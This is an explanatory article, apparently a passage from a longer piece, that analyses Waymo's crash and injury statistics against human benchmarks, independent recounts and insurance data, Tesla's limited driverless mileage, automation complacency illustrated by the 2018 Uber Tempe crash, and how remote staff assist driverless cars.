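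The number of nines also depends on how severe a crash must be to count. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, matched 648 Waymo crashes of every severity to 116 million miles, which comes to 5.6 crashes per million miles, or 5.3 nines. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles and fixed objects changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile an hour.

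Waymo's injury rate has hardly changed lately. In its data through December 2025, Waymo reported 0.71 injury crashes per million miles against 3.90 for human drivers, or 6.1 nines against 5.4. Over the 100 million miles added since then, it had about 61 more injury crashes. The old rate would have produced about 72, and the difference could easily be chance. Waymo's researchers had already found an 80% reduction relative to human drivers over the first 7.1 million miles. Waymo has kept its lead over human drivers while expanding, but its injury record shows no clear progress toward more nines.

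### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo takes data on its own crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and on human drivers' crashes from state police records. It adjusts the data in several ways to make the two comparable.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles without a driver. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen on freeways. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The results therefore apply to city streets in a few warm places, and the data for both Waymo and human drivers include little snow.

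Waymo also calculates the human rate by counting crashed vehicles rather than crashes, which makes the rate higher. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

Waymo also adjusts for crashes that people don't report to police. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate by about 47%. It doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes human drivers look a little safer than they are.

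Waymo weights the human crash rate by where its own cars drive. If they drive a tenth of their miles in a district with many crashes, that district's human crash rate gets a tenth of the weight in the benchmark. Waymo can't do the same for time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Crash rates are higher at night, so if Waymo's cars drive a larger share of their miles at night than human drivers do, the comparison probably makes them look less safe than they are.

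### A recount by IIHS

Waymo writes the crash reports, measures the miles and chooses the benchmark, so an outside check is useful. Anyone can download its data and repeat the calculation, and journals have published the method after peer review. But neither check would reveal an error in the mileage, which no outside body measures.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, removed minor crashes from Waymo's count. Waymo instead adds an estimate of unreported crashes to the human count. The researchers read the companies' written accounts of crashes between July 2021 and December 2024, and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They treated an airbag deployment as a reason to report a crash, but not damage to an expensive roof sensor.

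The 1,692 records covered 977 separate incidents once duplicates were removed. Excluding incidents off public roads, those with a human driving and events that weren't really crashes left 736, of which 159 were judged at least possibly reportable. Driverless Waymos were involved in 64 of these over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower (with a 95% interval of about 60% to 75%). Expressed as reliability per mile, that is 5.9 nines for Waymo and 5.4 for human drivers. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost exactly Waymo's own result.

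The recount isn't fully independent. The researchers used Waymo's mileage, and Waymo's safety page quotes IIHS's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". The researchers also had to rely on the companies' crash accounts, which can be slanted. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had an AI model read such accounts and decide which vehicle struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model concluded this from the text in only seven of them.

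### Why San Francisco matters so much

Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whom Waymo quotes in Waymo's *From the road* (2026), says that consistent results across locations support the company's conclusions. But Waymo and IIHS disagree sharply about San Francisco. Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes there, 90%, while Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. (They found a 3% increase in Austin, but it rests on two crashes.)

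Part of the reason is that they use very different human benchmarks. Removing Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes makes its injury benchmarks easier to compare with IIHS's:

| Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's benchmark | Without unreported crashes | IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
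| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

The two benchmarks nearly match in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is more than three times as high as Teoh and colleagues'. The most likely reason is that Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo is right that crowded streets have more crashes per mile, so an unweighted average understates how difficult its driving is. It is harder to know how much to adjust for this. This matters because San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo expects of human drivers.

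Waymo still shows an overall reduction in injury crashes under less favorable assumptions. Using IIHS's rate for San Francisco, adjusted for unreported crashes, lowers the reduction from 82% to 71%. Removing the adjustment for unreported crashes everywhere lowers it to 57%, but that understates the reduction because Waymo's own count includes injuries that police never recorded.

The number of injuries prevented is much less certain than the finding that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. In September Waymo wrote that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. It based that figure on 841 fewer injury crashes than expected from the benchmark, counting one injured person per crash. Under the harshest assumptions above, the difference would be about 240 crashes.

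### Which crashes remain

Waymo's advantage varies greatly by type of crash. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Kusano and colleagues divided crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives their figures as 96% fewer intersection crashes, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, and 82% fewer cyclist and motorcycle crashes. Waymo's latest data cover nearly five times as many miles and show a similar pattern:

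| Injury crashes in 271.3 million miles | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Nines gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 1.4 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 0.3 |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 1.1 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 1.6 |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | 0.9 |
| With motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 0.7 |

Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, and other drivers probably cause most of them. In a smaller sample, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often, though the second difference could be due to chance. Jang used recorded points of contact instead of the companies' accounts and found that other vehicles hit automated vehicles from behind about eight times as often as the reverse.

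Waymo can prevent only some of these crashes by driving better. If other drivers keep hitting its cars at the same rate, its injury figure will eventually stop improving, even if its own mistakes become ten times rarer. This may be one reason for the lack of progress since December. A count of at-fault crashes would show improvements in the software more clearly, but Waymo doesn't publish one, saying fault is a legal question.

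Teoh and colleagues found no safety advantage for cyclists. Three Waymo crashes involved cyclists, slightly more than human drivers would have had over the same distance. But with so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo's larger count, 9 against an expected 65, is much stronger evidence.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims offer some evidence about responsibility. Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare claims other people made against Waymo with claims against human drivers. Jang reports that in 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo had nine claims for property damage, 88% fewer than human drivers in the same regions, and two for bodily injury, 92% fewer. For bodily injury, that is 7.1 nines per mile for Waymo and about 6.0 for human drivers. With only two injury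 claims, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 70% to 99%.

Swiss Re's name on the study doesn't make it independent, because three people who wrote an earlier version, covering 3.8 million miles, also wrote Waymo's crash papers. The larger study helps answer the objection that Waymo's new cars have an unfair advantage over the many old ones in the average for human drivers. Compared with human drivers in vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

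Nobody has made the same comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo's injury-crash rate is less than a fifth of the average driver's, so Waymo exceeds the British standard of a careful and competent driver unless careful drivers are more than five times as safe as average. There isn't enough data to tell whether they are.

### Empty cars

Robotaxis often drive empty, on the way to a passenger or a depot. Teoh and colleagues found that about half of the driverless Waymos in the crashes they studied were empty. This makes an injury less likely in any given crash, because an empty car can injure only people outside it.

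In Jang's sample of 167 driverless crashes, 28% involved an injury, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. When the automated vehicle had somebody inside, the share was 44%. Counting only those crashes narrows the gap from about 38 percentage points to 22, so empty cars account for about 42% of the original gap.

Jang's figures describe what happens once a crash has occurred, not how often cars crash, so they don't show that 42% of Waymo's safety advantage disappears. If Waymo's injury crashes rose by the same proportion as the share in Jang's sample, from 28% to 44%, Waymo would have about 1.04 per million miles instead of 0.67, still 72% fewer than the human benchmark. This estimate is crude, partly because Jang's sample includes Cruise's cars and because cars with passengers may drive on different streets at different times.

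Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes also fell by 82%. Empty seats can't explain that reduction. Waymo still has about a third fewer injury crashes than human drivers after the rough correction for empty cars is combined with both of the harsh changes to the benchmark.

### Too few miles to settle deaths

Fatal crashes are so rare that the evidence is still limited. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving any company's Level 4 vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024. Waymo's vehicles drove 50 million driverless miles in that period. Human drivers in the same areas would be expected to have about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, and a fleet only as safe as those drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

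Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes because, it says, it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on three Waymo crashes that caused a serious injury or death, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark, so at most three of the crashes covered were fatal. The three-crash count could rise if Waymo obtains police reports that reveal more cases.

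The table shows what each possible count would mean. The human rate for comparison, from IIHS data, is 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is twice the national death rate, partly because it counts each vehicle in a fatal crash.

| Waymo's fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Rate per 100 million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.01 to 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.09 to 2.7 |
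| 3 | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.2 |

Waymo's fatal crash rate would be significantly lower than the human rate if there were zero or one fatal crashes. With two or three, it would probably still be lower, but the interval would include the human rate. A single crash could therefore change the conclusion, even if another driver caused it by hitting a stopped Waymo.

Waymo has also tried to estimate its effect on deaths by reconstructing fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating them with its software driving one of the vehicles. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a reason to expect fewer deaths, but the result depends on the company's simulator, and reconstructions of human drivers' crashes can't reveal new kinds of fatal error that only the software would make.

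The record for serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo had three serious-injury crashes against an expected 58, so the reduction is plausibly between about 85% and 99%. If the ratio of deaths to serious injuries is no higher in Waymo's crashes than in human drivers' crashes, Waymo's death rate should be far lower too.

### Failures that end without a crash

Crash records can't include harm that happens without a collision. The illegal school-bus passes that led to Waymo's recall put children at risk but didn't raise its crash rate. If a Waymo stops in a flooded junction and delays an ambulance, any injury the delay causes the patient won't appear in the crash records either.

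Waymo partly answers this objection by counting crashes in which its car stops unexpectedly and another vehicle hits it. But if a driver swerves around the stopped car and hits a cyclist, the crash doesn't count unless something also touches the Waymo. Waymo excludes such cases because police data leave out human-driven vehicles that nothing touched. The exclusion makes the comparison fairer, but it omits a hazard that may be more common with robotaxis, since they sometimes stop where a human driver would keep going.

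Regulators would need separate measures for these failures, such as illegal passes per thousand school-bus encounters or minutes of blocked traffic per million miles. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally and block junctions, so each measure would need a human benchmark.

### Tesla's shorter record

Waymo's results are weak evidence about other companies' cars. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 possibly reportable crashes by Cruise's driverless cars, 38 of them in 2023, but could not calculate a crash rate because they had no comparable mileage data. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) argues that federal data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

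Tesla has reported too few miles to show that its robotaxis are safer than human drivers. Even if nobody was injured in the 380,000 unsupervised miles it reported in July, the 3/M rule shows only that the injury-crash rate is below about 8 per million miles, or 5.1 nines. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average driver would have a 29% chance of covering 380,000 miles without an injury crash.

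Tesla's claim of "zero notable incidents" in those miles also excludes any crashes in which other road users hit its stationary cars. Waymo's comparison counts such a crash if it injures someone and the car isn't legally parked.

If Tesla's 608,130 miles in Dallas without a safety monitor included no injury crashes, the upper limit on its injury crash rate would fall to 4.9 per million miles, still above the human average of 3.77 across Waymo's five areas. Tesla would need about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show that its rate is below that average.

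In December, Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but the total may include supervised miles, in which a person could have prevented some of the crashes. The miles would be much better evidence if they were all driverless. Over that distance, human drivers at Waymo's benchmark rate would have about 38 injury crashes, while cars as safe as Waymo's would have about seven.

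## How well can a person in the car catch its mistakes?

If some of Tesla's 10 million "autonomous" miles had a person on hand to take over, two things had to go wrong before the software could cause a crash in those miles. The ADS had to make a dangerous mistake, and the person had to fail to correct it in time. If the ADS makes e dangerous mistakes per mile and the person catches a share c of them, then

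harm per mile = e × (1 − c)

Suppose the ADS makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and the person catches 99 in 100. A mistake then causes harm once every million miles. The person has added two nines to the ADS's four, for a total of six. At the pace Karpathy recalled from Tesla, engineers would need three to five years to gain two nines in software, while a company can train a safety driver in a few weeks.

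Suppose the ADS becomes ten times better, so it makes one dangerous mistake every 100,000 miles. If the person still caught 99 in 100, harm would follow only once every 10 million miles. But a bored person may catch only 90 in 100, and harm would then follow once every million miles, the same rate as before the software improved.

| Dangerous mistake every | Person catches | Harm every | Nines (ADS + person) |
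|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | 99% | 1 million miles | 4 + 2 |
| 100,000 miles | 99% | 10 million miles | 5 + 2 |
| 100,000 miles | 90% | 1 million miles | 5 + 1 |
| 100,000 miles | 50% | 200,000 miles | 5 + 0.3 |
| 1 million miles | 0% | 1 million miles | 6 + 0 |

These catch rates are invented, but a better ADS does give the person fewer mistakes to catch. A safety driver who covers 200 miles a shift would see a dangerous mistake every 50 shifts with the first ADS, every 500 shifts (about two working years) with the second, and about every 20 years with six nines. An owner who drives 10,000 miles a year would see one every year with the first, every 10 years with the second, and every 100 years with six nines.

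### Why people catch less as the machine improves

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before anyone sold a car that could steer itself. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers who consider human operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. These designers also ask the operator to check that the machine is working, although they installed it because it does the job better than the operator.

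People are bad at monitoring a system that rarely fails. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a source of information effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Operators also stop monitoring equipment closely once it has worked well for a long time, because they come to trust it. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

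Skill also fades without practice, especially the fine timing of control movements. An expert who has spent months watching a machine may be clumsy when it fails, which is when the job is hardest. Operators also need time to understand the situation. Bainbridge noted that some plant operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, while a driver who looks up from a phone has only a second or two to understand the road.

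She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most investment in training people. But she didn't think training was enough for failures that develop within a few seconds. She thought these failures need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. Many dangerous mistakes in driving develop that quickly.

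The half-hour limit may not apply on a city street, where more happens than on a control panel. It is more likely to apply on a long motorway drive with driver assistance. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) explains that such drives are monotonous and give drivers very little to do, which makes them slower to notice when the car fails to respond to a threat.

### Vigilance and takeover experiments

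Experiments in driving simulators partly support Bainbridge. In one by Greenlee and colleagues, people pressed a button whenever they noticed a hazard during a 40-minute drive. Those with driver assistance did about as well overall as those driving by hand, but their performance fell more as the drive went on. They raised more false alarms and got worse at telling hazards from harmless events. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) summarises that result and points out that pressing a button is not the same as braking.

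Their own experiment measured how drivers used the controls. Each of 48 regular drivers made four trips through a simulated town, two by hand and two with driver assistance and their hands off the wheel. Every trip had six events, such as a pedestrian walking out of an alley, and three of the six would end in a crash unless the driver acted. Most people reacted before the possible hazard became a real one when they drove by hand, but tended to react afterwards when they used driver assistance.

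Lee and colleagues had told participants that the car could not detect or respond to any hazard, so the late reactions can't come from a belief that the car would brake. They had also told participants to keep the automation on as much as possible, which may explain some of the delay. But many owners also want to keep it on, since they paid for it.

Other researchers measure how long people need to take control after the car asks them to. They usually count a driver as having taken control once he or she turns the wheel by more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. In one that pooled earlier studies, the average time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 40 miles an hour,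 a car covers 160 feet in 2.72 seconds and more than 1,100 feet in 19.79.

Takeover times were shorter in real cars. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Those drivers may have been more alert than volunteers in a simulator, who know they can't be hurt. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers took 2.58 seconds on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic, while talking on the phone added less than 0.4 seconds.

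Average response times don't show how slow the slowest drivers are, and those drivers matter most for safety. A few people take far longer than the rest, and a warning that gives the average driver just enough time will come too late for many others. But drivers may treat very early warnings as false alarms and ignore them.

All these times start with a request from the car. In a silent failure, the ADS doesn't detect its mistake, so it gives no warning and the driver has to notice the danger first. A study that Lee and colleagues cite found that people reacted to silent failures faster with their hands on the wheel than off it.

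Researchers have recently begun to stage silent failures, but they have to do so far more often than the failures would happen on the road. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the car heads for a collision with a motorcycle on every automated drive. In *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), each driver practises on one silent failure and then faces six more. If an ADS made one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, its owner would take about six years to experience six such mistakes.

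These experiments are likely to overestimate the catch rate, because participants who expect the car to fail are probably more alert than drivers whose cars have worked for months. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* is also likely to overestimate drivers' performance, because it tested young, experienced and attentive drivers in real cars. It describes their takeover times as relatively short reference values.

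Measuring the catch rate on real roads would take a very long time. By the 3/M rule, a company's safety drivers would have to catch about 300 dangerous mistakes without missing any to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in 100. Encountering that many mistakes takes 3 million miles if the ADS makes one every 10,000 miles, and 30 million if it makes one every 100,000.

### The Tempe crash

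On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A safety driver sat behind the wheel of the car, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental ADS. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera.

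| Seconds before impact | ADS | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | had not yet detected Herzberg | looked down towards the center console |
| 5.6 | detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle | looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | switched between "vehicle" and "other", with no predicted path into the car's way | looking down |
| 2.6 | reclassified her as a bicycle, still not in the car's way | looking down |
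| 1.5 | classified her as "other", partly in its lane, and planned to steer around her | looking down |
| 1.2 | classified her as a bicycle directly in its path and held back braking for one second | looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | looking at the road |
| 0.02 | switched off as the driver took over | turned the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. Its sensors had detected her in plenty of time, but the software discarded its record of her movement each time it reclassified her, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. Uber also hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company's safety drivers routinely encountered them.

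Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Whenever the software detected an emergency that needed hard braking, it waited while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. If a crash was still unavoidable after that second, the software would not brake as hard as it could to soften the impact. Uber was relying on the safety driver to deal with the emergencies that its software handled worst, but the software did not alert the driver when the delay began.

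The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down toward the bottom of the console, where she had put the phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the almost three minutes before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, which was probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

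About 19 minutes earlier, the ADS had warned the same driver that it was switching off, and she took control three seconds later, so she could evidently take over when warned. Before the crash, the ADS reported no fault, and the only alert came a fifth of a second before impact.

Uber also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The emergency braking prevented a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

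The other safeguard was a second employee in the passenger seat, whose main job was to record unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 Uber combined this job with the driver's so that it could run more test cars. According to Fortune (2019), other companies, including Cruise, were using two people at the time. A second person might have noticed Herzberg, and the driver would have found it harder to watch television next to a colleague.

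The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but called it a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine poorly because it rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times with the automated driving system driving, had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award. Uber had caught 18 other safety drivers breaking its phone rules in less than a year, even though supervisors seldom checked the videos. She chose to stream a show, and a more conscientious driver might have saved Herzberg, but Uber had good reason to expect that some of its drivers would stop paying attention.

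### Trained safety drivers and ordinary owners

Uber had chosen its safety drivers by their driving records and trained them for at least three weeks, including practice on a closed course with motorized dummies that moved into the car's path. It told them to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. This posture lets a driver react faster after noticing a hazard, but doesn't help the driver notice it.

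When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited each person to four hours in the driver's seat per shift. A new camera system alerted the driver and a supervisor whenever the driver looked away from the road for several seconds. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, after changing the frequency of its own radars. It tested the cars on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour.

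A second observer helps most if the two people's lapses are independent, as with two sensor systems. That is unlikely, because they sit through the same uneventful hours and each may assume the other is watching.

Ordinary owners of cars with driver assistance have had none of this training, and no supervisor checks on them. They can also use the system when they are tired and least able to supervise it. But they may keep their driving skills if they still drive some trips by hand.

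Federal investigators have repeatedly found owners paying too little attention. The NTSB blamed driver inattention and overreliance on automation, among other causes, for crashes of Teslas using Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance system, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. After the Williston crash, it asked six carmakers to find better ways to sense when drivers weren't engaged and to warn them.

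In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after NHTSA found that Autopilot's checks on driver attention might not be enough to prevent misuse. In October 2025, the agency opened an investigation into reports that Teslas using Full Self-Driving had run red lights and driven into the wrong lane. If the reports are accurate, the software made mistakes that drivers did not correct in time. But the reports can't show what share of mistakes drivers catch, because owners have little reason to report a mistake they corrected.

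A camera that tracks the driver's eyes can detect someone looking at a phone, which would have helped in Tempe. It is less useful when a driver looks at the road while thinking about something else, just as Bainbridge's operators wrote down numbers without noticing them. Owners may also come to rely on the camera's warnings to know when to pay attention.

### What supervised miles can show

A supervised fleet's crash record measures the ADS and the person together. Suppose a fleet has one serious crash per million miles with safety drivers aboard. If they catch 99% of dangerous mistakes, the same cars would crash once every 10,000 miles without them. If they catch 90%, the cars would crash once every 100,000 miles, and if they catch half, once every 500,000. The crash record is the same in all three cases, so the company can't tell from it whether removing the safety drivers would double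 its crashes or multiply them by 100.

A bad supervised record is therefore much more informative than a good one. If the cars crash more often than human drivers even with safety drivers to correct them, they will almost certainly do worse alone, unless the safety drivers are causing crashes by interfering. A crash rate below that of human drivers could mean that the software is excellent or that the safety drivers are catching many of its mistakes.

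An outsider could not have learned from Uber's crash record before Tempe that its software didn't expect people to cross the road outside crosswalks. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents while the ADS was engaged. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber, and in two a passer-by vandalized it. In the other two, the Uber hit something, once a bent post in a bicycle lane and once a parked car, when the safety driver swerved away from oncoming traffic.

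Supervision can also change how the car drives. Understanding Robots points out that it is easier to let a car drive smoothly and confidently when somebody is ready to intervene. A company might make the software more cautious before it removes the safety driver, in which case the supervised miles would have been driven in a different style from the unsupervised ones.

Companies study takeovers, also called disengagements, to separate the software's performance from the safety driver's. After a takeover, nobody can see what the car would have done next. It might have braked half a second later or driven into a cyclist. Engineers therefore replay the recording in a simulator without the takeover and let the software continue. If most replays end safely, the safety driver was mostly taking over as a precaution.

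Small errors in the replays can greatly change the result. Suppose safety drivers take over 1,000 times in 100,000 miles, and the simulator predicts a crash in ten cases. The ADS then appears to make one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles. But if 1% of the takeovers the simulator predicts to be safe would really have ended in a crash, the true number is about 20, twice as many as it seemed. Replays also leave out mistakes that the safety driver didn't notice and that happened to do no harm, unless engineers search the recordings for them.

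The result also depends on how the simulator models other people. In its reconstruction of the Tempe crash, Volvo had Herzberg walk in a straight line at a constant speed, but a real pedestrian may stop, run or step back.

California provides the best-known public figures on takeovers. Companies that test there must report their collisions, mileage and disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles each year, according to Zheng and colleagues. People often rank the companies by miles per disengagement. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) called this metric crude because it includes takeovers that have nothing to do with safety, but they still thought the short distances between takeovers showed that the technology had far to go.

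The ranking is unreliable partly because companies can give their safety drivers different instructions. Uber expected its drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misclassified something. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will report many more takeovers than one with Uber's policy, even if both use the same software. Some companies also test on easier routes than others.

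A raw count also gives every takeover the same weight. The Tempe driver switched off the ADS by turning the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. A raw count would record that as one takeover, the same as a tap on the brakes near a parked van. It would have recorded no takeover if she hadn't touched the controls.

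## What do remote staff do for a car with nobody at the wheel?

A car without a safety driver has no takeovers to count, but its ADS can still request help from remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, and six other American companies described this help in letters to Senator Edward Markey, who had asked about their remote staff.

Suppose a robotaxi meets an unusual barrier in the lane where it is about to drop off a passenger. In Motional's letter, a request goes roughly like this:

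1. The ADS detects a situation it can't resolve and brings the car to a safe stop.
2. It sends a remote center its view of the scene and a plan for getting past.
3. A person approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes in a row.
4. The ADS checks the road again and follows the suggestion only if the way is clear.
5. If that fails, the car stays put and Motional may send somebody to it.

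Waymo's ADS often sends a request while it is still working on the problem, and Waymo claims in its letter that the ADS resolves the "vast majority" of these requests before anyone answers. Some requests are only for a person to check whether the cabin is clean, while others are for a path around an obstacle. In a Waymo video, the ADS delays following a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it. Each staff member answers a request and then returns to a pool to wait for the next, rather than watching particular cars.

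Remote staff also respond to crashes. After a Waymo hit a student in Santa Monica, California, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB.

### Network delay and human delay

Waymo gives its median one-way network delay as 150 milliseconds for American staff and 250 for staff abroad. Pictures have to reach the person and the answer has to come back, so a car at 40 miles an hour covers about 18 feet during the round trip with American staff and 29 feet with staff abroad. The person also needs time to look, understand and reply, and Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds". If it takes five seconds, the car covers nearly 300 feet, and moving the job from the Philippines to Arizona would shorten that distance by only about 12 feet.

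No realistic network would make remote guidance fast enough to prevent a collision, and the companies say they don't use it for that, though *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Markey's office, warns that milliseconds count when a car in sudden danger needs guidance. Delay matters instead because a person may approve a path that was clear when the camera recorded it but no longer is, so the ADS has to check the path again before moving.

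Delay is far more serious in remote driving, where a person steers the car using its camera images. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The table combines figures from Markey's office with those in the letters.

| Company | Location of remote staff | One-way delay in milliseconds | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 (US), 250 (abroad) | no |
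| Tesla | Austin, Palo Alto | undisclosed | up to 10 mph |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 to staff, 80 back | no |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | no |
| Zoox | United States | 333 at worst | no |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100–140, 500 at worst | no |
| Aurora | Coppell (Texas), Pittsburgh | undisclosed | no |

Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

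### Tesla's remote drivers

In its letter, Tesla describes remote driving as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for a field crew. Staff can take control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and the software limits the car's speed while they drive.

At least three cars have crashed while a remote driver was controlling them. In July 2025 a Tesla in Austin would not move forward, so the safety monitor asked for help. The remote driver accelerated, turned left, mounted the curb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles an hour. In January 2026 another remote driver in Austin hit a construction barricade at 9 miles an hour. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that neither car had passengers. Electrek (2026) reports a third crash, in Houston, and counts 22 separate incidents that Tesla has reported for its automated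 driving system.

If remote driving is as rare as Tesla says, it accounts for a tiny share of the miles but about one in seven of the incidents. This may be partly because remote drivers take over in awkward places. But the cars were moving slowly when they hit stationary fences and barricades, so the remote drivers probably had a poor view or poor control. The 10 mph limit makes such crashes less harmful but doesn't prevent them.

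### How many cars can one person serve?

Suppose each car sends a request every X miles, each request takes a person Y minutes, and cars average v miles an hour. A car then needs vY/X minutes of attention per hour, and one person working without a pause could serve

N = 60X/(vY) cars

The table assumes an average speed of 15 miles an hour.

| Miles between requests | Cars per person, 30 seconds each | Cars per person, 2 minutes each |
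|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 10 |
| 50 | 400 | 100 |
| 500 | 4,000 | 1,000 |

A real center needs spare staff so that cars seldom wait. If staff are busy only half the time, each person serves half as many cars as they would if they were always busy.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars get help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that it reveals little about the ADS, because so many requests resolve themselves, but said that requests per mile had fallen considerably. Motional said that about 90% of its requests in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now, because its cars have become better at going around them.

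The best public figures on how often remote staff help are old. In November 2023, Cruise said that its robotaxis received help every four to five miles, for 2% to 4% of their driving time. At that rate, one person working without a break could serve 25 to 50 cars.

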